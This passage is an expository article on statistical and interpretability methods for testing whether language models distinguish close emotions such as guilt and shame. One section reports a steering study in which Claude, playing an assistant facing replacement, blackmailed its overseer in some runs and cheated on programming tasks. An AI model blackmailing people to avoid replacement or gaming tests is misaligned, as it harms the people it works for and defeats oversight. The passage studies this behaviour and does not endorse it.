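Both are significant, so the average difference is equivalent to zero within ±0.5 bits. The 90 per cent confidence interval gives the same answer:

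0.10 ± 1.71 × 0.204, or −0.25 to 0.45.

The whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. (It is a 90 per cent interval because each one-sided test allows 5 per cent error.) But it extends past 0.3, so the data don't establish equivalence within ±0.3 bits. At that margin the result is inconclusive, because the data rule out neither zero nor a difference of 0.4 bits.

The choice of equivalence margin can decide the conclusion. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, all ten pairs of routing versions were equivalent at a margin of 0.03, but only five were at 0.02. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always choose one wide enough to find equivalence.

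It is still useful to report the narrowest range that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a test of what models can report about their own computation. For the 24 stories, that range is ±0.45 bits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and doesn't treat them as declaring equivalence. One of its bounds, from 33 observations, was ±0.427 standard deviations, which it considers too wide to count as a null result.

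### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 5 in favour of no difference means the data were five times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence, and one between 1/3 and 3 is too weak to decide between the hypotheses. A Bayes factor can therefore distinguish evidence for no difference from a lack of evidence, which a p-value cannot do.

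The difficult part is specifying how large a difference the alternative hypothesis predicts. "The model distinguishes guilt from shame" is too vague because it gives no size for the difference. Dienes suggests using another condition to set an upper limit. For instance, a test of whether imagining a golf swing improves it could assume that imagining helps no more than real practice. Similarly, the difference between guilt and fear could be the upper limit for the difference between guilt and shame, with every value from zero to that limit treated as equally plausible before the test.

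For the 24 stories, a normal approximation gives these results.

| Largest difference the alternative allows | Bayes factor in favour of no difference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 1.3 |
| 1 bit | 2.5 |
| 2 bits | 5.0 |
| 4 bits | 10.1 |

The data are the same in every row. They count strongly against a theory that allows anything up to 4 bits, because most of those values would be very unlikely to produce an average of 0.10. They hardly count against a theory that allows at most half a bit, because many values in that range fit the data well.

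The first row is consistent with the equivalence test, which excluded only differences of 0.5 bits or more in either direction. The Bayes factor compares a difference of exactly zero with a range that includes 0.1 and 0.2 bits, and twenty-four stories are too few to distinguish those values from zero.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) uses both methods on a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. In one comparison with 196 items, the effect was equivalent to zero within ±4.5 percentage points (p = .0415), and the Bayes factor was 11.89 in favour of no effect. The paper treats this as its only confirmed null result. It leaves another comparison unresolved because that comparison had fewer items, which widened the bound to ±15.2 points.

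P-values are a poor substitute for this calculation. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from one medical journal and found Bayes factors between 2.42 and 560.9 in favour of no effect. The p-values didn't predict which results had the strongest support, though larger samples tended to give stronger evidence.

### How many stories?

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors. With 24 stories, the standard error is 0.204 bits, so that difference is about 0.6 bits, and the test would often miss a difference of half a bit.

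Equivalence tests need power too. If the true difference were exactly zero, 24 stories would establish equivalence within ±0.5 bits only slightly more than half the time, so the invented researcher was rather lucky. The formula that Lakens gives, adapted to paired measurements, is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (standard deviation / margin)²

for 80 per cent power. A margin of ±0.5 bits requires about 35 stories, and ±0.3 bits about 96. If d varied between stories with a standard deviation of 2 bits instead of 1, even ±0.5 would require about 137.

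Running the same 24 stories again doesn't help, because the probabilities barely change. If the researcher repeats each story 100 times and treats the 2,400 results as independent, the calculated standard error falls to 0.020. The difference of 0.10 bits then appears both highly significant and equivalent to zero within ±0.14 bits, but neither conclusion is justified.

Lin compares this mistake to treating one person who reads 40 sentences as 40 participants. If the researcher collects sampled answers instead of probabilities, repeating a story does add some information, but only up to a point. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the correction that survey researchers use:

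design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per story and ρ measures how alike the answers to one story are. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The following figures assume ρ = 0.3.

| Stories | Answers per story | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
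| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 76 |
| 24 | 500 | 12,000 | 80 |
| 240 | 5 | 1,200 | 545 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same stories adds almost no information, whereas spreading the original number of answers over ten times as many stories makes the data about seven times as informative.

Repeated answers can give a very precise estimate of a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from the model's accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about guilt and shame in general concerns that wider population, so its uncertainty must account for which stories were chosen.

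Researchers sometimes notice late that their planned power doesn't match their final analysis. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) planned its sample around 72 pairs of results per model, but these came from only 36 programming tasks. The final analysis used the task as its unit, so the planned power no longer applied. The paper instead reports the smallest effects detectable with 36 tasks. It doesn't calculate power from the observed effect, since that would add no information beyond the p-value.

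### What a successful equivalence test establishes

If the 24 stories pass the equivalence test and the controls succeed, the researcher can say that this test, with these words and stories of this kind, doesn't separate guilt from shame by as much as half a bit on average. Lakens notes that equivalence tests in general apply only to "a specific operationalization" of a hypothesis. Another measure might still reveal a difference.

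A small average difference can hide large differences in individual stories. If d were normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 1.0, it would be more than half a bit from zero in about six stories out of ten. These differences aren't random error, because the model would produce them again from the same text. It might favour the matching word in some settings and the mismatching word in others.

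To check, the researcher can write a second guilt version of each story, with different details, and calculate d using it in place of the shame version. If d varies as much between two guilt versions as between guilt and shame, differences in wording probably explain the variation. If d varies much less between the two guilt versions, the model may be responding to the change of emotion in a way that doesn't show up in the average.

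### Several different tests

A broader claim needs tests that could fail for different reasons. For guilt and shame, the researcher could combine the word test with a labelling test, a prediction of what Anna does next, and a similarity judgement. Each test should have its own positive controls and, as far as possible, its own stories.

Different question formats matter for the same reason. Lin describes a case in which GPT-4 failed a question about whether a story character knew a fact, but succeeded when asked which was more likely. Its first answers reflected an unwillingness to commit, which repeating the same question would not have revealed.

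The controls also affect how much each null result counts. In the earlier calculation, five null results from mediocre tests reduced even odds that the model makes the distinction to about 0.04. If each test would detect a real difference 80 per cent of the time, three independent null results would reduce them to about 0.01. But the 80 per cent figure comes from other pairs of emotions, and a test that can distinguish guilt from disappointment may be less sensitive to the difference between guilt and shame, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

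If three of the four tests show equivalence and the fourth finds a difference that recurs with new stories, the model distinguishes guilt from shame in at least one task. The other three results help show where it doesn't use that distinction.

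## What do internal measurements show that outputs do not?

A researcher who has a model's parameters can measure its hidden states directly and may find differences between guilt and shame that no output test detected. Outputs also leave open how large the difference between two emotions is compared with other differences between texts, and at which layer and position it first appears. Measuring hidden states helps answer both questions.

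### Two clusters and 28 labels

Iyer and colleagues also recorded hidden states for the same 36,308 comments, for which their seven models often failed to name the expected emotion. They took the state at the last position of a prompt that asked for the emotion, then grouped the states with k-means, which doesn't use the emotion labels. This method divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k, so that each point lies close to the average of its cluster.

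The researchers tried every k from 2 to 35 and scored each grouping by its silhouette. If a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster is a, and its average distance to the nearest other cluster is b, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In all seven models, the average score was highest with two clusters (k = 2). The researchers then compared the two clusters with the comments' sentiment using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive comments in one cluster with the share of negative comments in the other. It ranged from .783 to .837, where chance is about .5. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not follow the split.

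The clearest division in the hidden states is therefore roughly one of valence. This doesn't establish the coarse reading, because a silhouette depends on everything that makes two texts different. Suppose topic and wording typically put two stories about the same emotion 5 units apart. Guilt and fear stories differ by a further 2 units in a second, perpendicular direction, and pleasant and unpleasant stories differ by 20 units in a third direction, perpendicular to both. By Pythagoras' theorem, a guilt story is about √(5² + 2²) = 5.4 units from a fear story. Treating guilt and fear as separate clusters then gives a silhouette of (5.4 − 5) / 5.4 = 0.07, while two clusters for valence give about 0.75. A linear probe could still separate guilt from fear perfectly, provided that topic and wording don't shift stories along the direction in which guilt and fear differ.

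Iyer and colleagues' linear probes did find finer distinctions. They trained each probe on 70 per cent of the comments and scored it on comments it had not seen. The last column of the table is not in the paper but follows from the scores. By the same reasoning as for the 135 emotion words, a linear probe that could tell apart only K kinds of comment would have a macro F1 of at most K divided by the number of labels, because every label it never used would have an F1 of zero.

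| Labels | Macro F1 of the linear probes, seven models | Fewest kinds of comment the lowest score requires |
|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | .360 to .404 | 11 |
| 7 groups | .514 to .556 | 4 |
| 4 groups | .623 to .654 | 3 |

The scores on the 28 emotions are the lowest, but they are the strongest evidence of fine distinctions. If the hidden states kept only valence, the macro F1 on these emotions could be at most .07 (2/28), and if they kept only the seven groups, it could be at most .25. The figure of 11 is approximate because a rare label such as "grief" has only about six test comments. Some of the 11 kinds may also differ more in vocabulary than in emotion, since grateful people often write "thanks".

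Every linear probe scored higher on the 28 emotions than the model's own answers, which reached at most .289. But each probe had learned how the GoEmotions raters used their labels from about 25,000 labelled comments, while the models were given at most a list of the label names, so the gap doesn't show that the models fail to use what they know.

### Fear and nervousness, embarrassment and remorse

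With k set to 28, two comments with the same label landed in the same cluster 14 to 18 per cent of the time. The rate was 5 to 6 per cent for comments with different labels from the same family, and about 3 per cent for comments with labels from different families. So even clusters formed without labels reflect specific emotions to some extent, as well as families.

Some pairs of emotions overlapped heavily. In every model, fear and nervousness were one of the three most often mixed pairs out of 378, and embarrassment and remorse, the closest GoEmotions labels to shame and guilt, were in the top seven. Iyer and colleagues point out that their linear probes do not test such pairs, because a single classifier handles all 28 labels. It could score .40 overall and still confuse fear with nervousness every time.

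Training a separate linear probe for the pair would be a better test, but only 85 comments are labelled "nervousness", so a 15 per cent test set would contain about 13 of them. The human raters also agreed relatively poorly about nervousness. The clusters may overlap partly because of inconsistent labels, and the same could be true of other close pairs.

### One large direction and many smaller ones

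Iyer and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for each label, which gives 28 points. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which such points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most in what remains, and so on. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is n when n directions share the variance equally. If the labels differed only in valence, all 28 points would lie on a line and the effective rank would be 1. In the seven models, the effective rank was roughly 8 to 12, out of a possible 27, at the layer where the clusters matched the labels best.

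A dominant valence direction is compatible with figures like these. Suppose valence accounts for 27 per cent of the variance and ten other directions account for 7.3 per cent each. Valence then explains almost four times as much variance as any other direction, but the effective rank is still 9.6. The ten smaller directions together hold nearly three quarters of the variance and could represent whatever separates guilt from fear.

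Some of the measured dimensions may be artifacts of the sample, though. The average for "grief" comes from 39 comments, so it partly reflects what those comments happened to be about. Such chance differences between labels raise the effective rank without adding any distinction between emotions.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Reddit comments vary in topic, length and style, and few of them express a rare emotion. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, avoided this problem in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) by using generated stories. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories through the same model and averaged its hidden states over each story, starting at the 50th token,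 by which point the emotion should be apparent.

The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = average state over the stories about e − average over all emotions.

Because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, the subtraction removes most of what the topics contribute. The researchers also removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues. A hidden state that points in a similar direction to v(e) then counts as evidence of e.

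The two largest principal components of the 171 vectors explained 26 and 15 per cent of the variance. Across the 45 words that also have human ratings, the first component correlated with pleasantness at .81 and the second with arousal at .66. Sofroniew and colleagues call this unsurprising, and expect that a much simpler analysis of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show a similar structure.

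They also wrote twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, meant to suggest "guilty", somebody forgot their mother's birthday and she found out that they had been at a party. Across the messages, the hidden states just before the model's reply generally lined up well with the vector for the intended emotion. Multiplying the "guilty" vector by the model's output vectors shows which tokens it makes more probable, and the top five included "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". Since the vector also raises the probability of "shame", the nearest neighbour of guilt, it remains unclear how well the model separates the two emotions.

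### Where and when the difference appears

Emotion vectors can show whether a model represents an emotion before it reaches words such as "Tom felt". In one pair of messages, someone feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wants help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. The early layers showed no clear difference along the "terrified" vector at the digit that differs. In later layers, the dangerous dose gave higher values, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. The model had represented the danger before it began its answer, even though the message was cheerful.

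A single measurement at the end of a story could still miss a character's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, not how a character feels throughout the story. When a text says that one person is calm and another is not, and later refers to one of them as "her", the later layers represent that person's emotion again. A low value for guilt at the last full stop of Tom's story would therefore be weak evidence that the model does not represent his guilt, and it would be better to measure where his name comes up again.

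### Does steering work by emotion or by valence?

Finding a vector does not show that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the vector to its hidden states while it runs and recording what changes. The idea predates the work on Claude. In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported that a network trained to predict text byte by byte had developed a single unit that represented sentiment and also influenced its output. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found directions for several emotions in language models, and steering along them changed, among other things, how often a model refused requests.

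Several of the effects in Claude follow valence. When the model chose between two activities, adding the vector for "blissful" to an activity made it more attractive, and adding "hostile" made it less attractive. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect correlated closely with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand (r = .85). The vectors for "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model agree with users too readily, and those for "desperate", "angry" and "afraid" made it harsher. But preference and harshness are each a single scale, like a rating from −3 to +3, so they could hardly have shown what distinguishes fear from anger.

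Tests of misbehaviour under pressure are more informative. In one, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's assistant that was about to be replaced and had the means to blackmail the person in charge. It resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs without steering, 72 per cent with the "desperate" vector added, and none with that vector subtracted. Adding the "calm" vector also prevented blackmail. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less frequent, which valence can't explain, though it could explain the other results.

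The result for nervousness is evidence against explaining the behaviour by valence and arousal together, although desperation is agitated and sadness usually is not. Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and agitated, yet subtracting the nervousness vector made blackmail more frequent, while subtracting the desperation vector stopped it. With the nervousness vector subtracted, the model expressed few of its usual moral reservations. This is the study's best evidence that steering can have effects specific to an emotion, although it comes from one kind of scenario and two emotions that are not especially close.

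The "desperate" vector also contains whatever else the stories about desperation have in common, such as deadlines and a lack of alternatives, so its effect may come more from urgency than from emotion. To test a close pair such as guilt and shame, a researcher could steer the model along the difference between their vectors, v(guilty) − v(ashamed), which cancels what they share. If this made the model more likely to write that Tom confesses, and steering the opposite way made it more likely to write that he hides, then the difference between guilt and shame can influence what the model writes.

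Steering can also reveal influences that an output test would miss. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time with the "desperate" vector subtracted and about 70 per cent of the time with it added. In the example that the researchers print, the steered model's text shows no sign of desperation, so searching it for emotional language would not have revealed the vector's influence.

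### Valence, arousal and the rest of the space

Sofroniew and colleagues studied one closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements on it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied their procedure to the version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that has not been further trained as an assistant. The original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones.

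The valence result replicated well. The first component explained 26.7 per cent of the variance and correlated .72 with human ratings of valence. The second correlated .67 with arousal, almost the same as in Claude, but only in the later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated.

The number of emotions also explains an apparent conflict with Sun, Yan and colleagues' *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026). They made vectors for the 27 GoEmotions emotions by subtracting the average hidden state for neutral comments from the average for each emotion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component alone correlated .89 with valence, but no single component correlated above .54 with arousal. When Hollowell repeatedly drew 27 of the 171 emotions at random, arousal no longer lined up with the second component in two-thirds of the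 draws, and the median correlation fell to .43.

Sun and colleagues raised the arousal correlation to .87 by fitting a weighted sum of several components to the model's own ratings of the 27 labels. Fitting several weights to only 27 numbers would be expected to improve the correlation somewhat. In a stricter test, they projected the hidden states for 44,728 single words onto the fitted directions and compared the results with people's ratings of those words. The correlation was .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal, perhaps because a single word gives too little context to judge arousal.

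Choi and Weber's April 2026 study of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B describes the emotions in the plane as lying along a curve, much like the V shape in human ratings, instead of around a circle. Hollowell finds a weak version of the same pattern (r = .24) and notes that the curvature is small by Choi and Weber's figures. The three studies agree that valence is the leading dimension and differ mainly on how separate arousal is.

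Even anger and fear are close together in the plane of valence and arousal, so the plane can't show how finely a model represents emotions. Anything that separates such close pairs must lie mostly in the other components, which account for about 60 per cent of the variance in both Claude and Gemma. Researchers have named and tested far less of that part of the space than of the plane.

### What changes with model size

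*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extends the measurements to three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without training as an assistant. The table gives the figures for the versions without this training. The participation ratio, 1/Σᵢ pᵢ², is another way to count directions. Like the effective rank, it equals n when n directions share the variance equally.

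| Parameters | First component's share of variance | Its correlation with valence | Participation ratio | Layer where the emotion's own word enters the top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 31.6% | .711 | 6.9 | 0 of 26 |
| 9 billion | 29.8% | .715 | 7.3 | 0 of 42 |
| 27 billion | 26.7% | .720 | 8.4 | 23 of 46 |

Valence has a smaller share in the larger models, the opposite of what Hollowell had predicted. Hollowell also had a simple classifier assign new stories to the emotion with the nearest average, and it picked the right one of the 171 about equally often at every model size. The larger models therefore seem to spread the same distinctions over more directions rather than represent emotions more finely. In other model families, however, Zhang and Zhong reported in 2025 that linear probes separated emotions better as models grew, so whether larger models represent emotions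 more finely remains an open question.

For the last column, Hollowell multiplied each emotion vector by the output vectors of all 256,000 tokens and ranked the tokens. The column gives the first layer at which the median emotion's own word, such as "angry" for the anger vector, ranked in the top 10,000. In the two smaller models, the median word was already in the top 10,000 after the first layer. In the largest, it rose from about rank 23,700 at layer 22 to about 5,400 at layer 23. The relations between the emotion vectors also settled into their later form at about that depth.

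A word in the top 10,000, which is the top 4 per cent, can still be unlikely. Reaching that rank early is weak evidence that the small models have inferred anything, because after one layer the hidden states may still largely reflect the words in the story, and a story about anger contains many words related to "angry". The difference may not be due to size, since Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the largest from scratch.

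The rows for guilt show how misleading this projection can be. In both versions of the 27-billion-parameter model, the top token for the "guilty" vector was "guilt". In both 9-billion versions, none of the top five tokens was related to emotion. Yet Hollowell could predict an emotion's vector in one model from its vector in another, using a single rotation and rescaling fitted to other emotions. Across 15 pairs of models, the prediction was closest to the correct emotion in every case but one. Guilt therefore has much the same position relative to other emotions in the 9-billion models as in the larger ones, although its vector doesn't align with the word.

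### Controls for linear probes

A linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it may learn a task that has little to do with how the model represents the text. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which assign each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The researcher trains one probe on the real labels and another of the same kind on the random labels, then compares their accuracy. If the same kind of probe does nearly as well on the random labels, it can evidently memorise words, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about how the model represents the text.

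Emotion data need a different version of this check because a comment usually occurs only once. Nothing could predict random labels for new comments, so every linear probe would pass. Stories written on 100 fixed topics would work better. The researcher could give each topic a random label and test the probe on new stories about the same topics. If the probe identified these labels as accurately as it identified guilt or fear, the result would show that emotion is only one of many things a probe can extract from hidden states.

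Good results on new examples from the same source as the training data don't show that a classifier has learned the intended distinction. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues with 15 emotions to identify how a speaker feels even when the words don't express it. On dialogues it hadn't seen, it identified the emotion a speaker was hiding 76 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent by chance. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that produced the highest values had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

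The prompt also affects what internal measurements find. When Iyer and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B only the comment, the agreement between clusters and the 28 labels was .106, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they asked the model to identify the emotion, the agreement was .171. A distinction found after such a question may be absent from the hidden states when the model is only continuing a story. Iyer and colleagues also note that neither their clusters nor their linear probes test whether a model uses the distinctions they find. Of the internal studies described here, those that steer a model come closest to testing this.

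### Categories that come with the stories

A researcher who computes a vector for each of 171 emotions from stories about them will get 171 vectors, whether or not the model distinguishes all 171 emotions. Claude, which wrote the stories, may describe "scared" characters in slightly different words from "frightened" ones, and averaging over 1,200 stories for each emotion makes even slight differences measurable. In the replication on Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of .987, where 1 means the same direction. The remaining difference could come from how Gemma represents the two emotions or from how Claude writes about them.

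To see how much the wording contributes, Hollowell built a second set of vectors from the fixed numbers that represent each token before the first layer. These numbers are the same in every context, so they can't reflect any inference about a character. In these vectors, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of .960, and the first component correlated .48 with valence, though the second correlated only .18 with arousal. In the later comparison, such vectors matched every emotion with its counterpart in another model. Hollowell also built one model's vectors from stories on half the topics and another model's from stories on the other half. Comparing the words in the two sets of stories paired the emotions correctly 88 per cent of the time, about as well as the hidden states did.

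The fine differences were also mostly absent in the ordinary text where the vectors had their highest values. Hollowell took 16 vectors for words such as "scared" and "frightened" and found the 20 places in 47,274 documents where each was highest. The 320 results came from only 72 different places, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. Many of the passages described physical signs such as a racing heart. Vectors with similar directions were also high and low on the same tokens throughout the best-matching documents (r = .907), which Hollowell takes as evidence that the structure is not peculiar to Claude's stories. But two vectors that point almost the same way will give similar values for nearly any text, so this is weaker support than it seems.

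Stories by other writers would help to separate the model's distinctions from the author's. The evidence so far is limited and mixed. Hollowell reports that Maheswaran and Desarkar found in 2026 that emotion vectors from different data sets could replace one another with little loss. In the same year, Van der Ben and colleagues compared two collections of stories and found that the highest correlation with arousal was .17 to .21 in one and .41 to .45 in the other.
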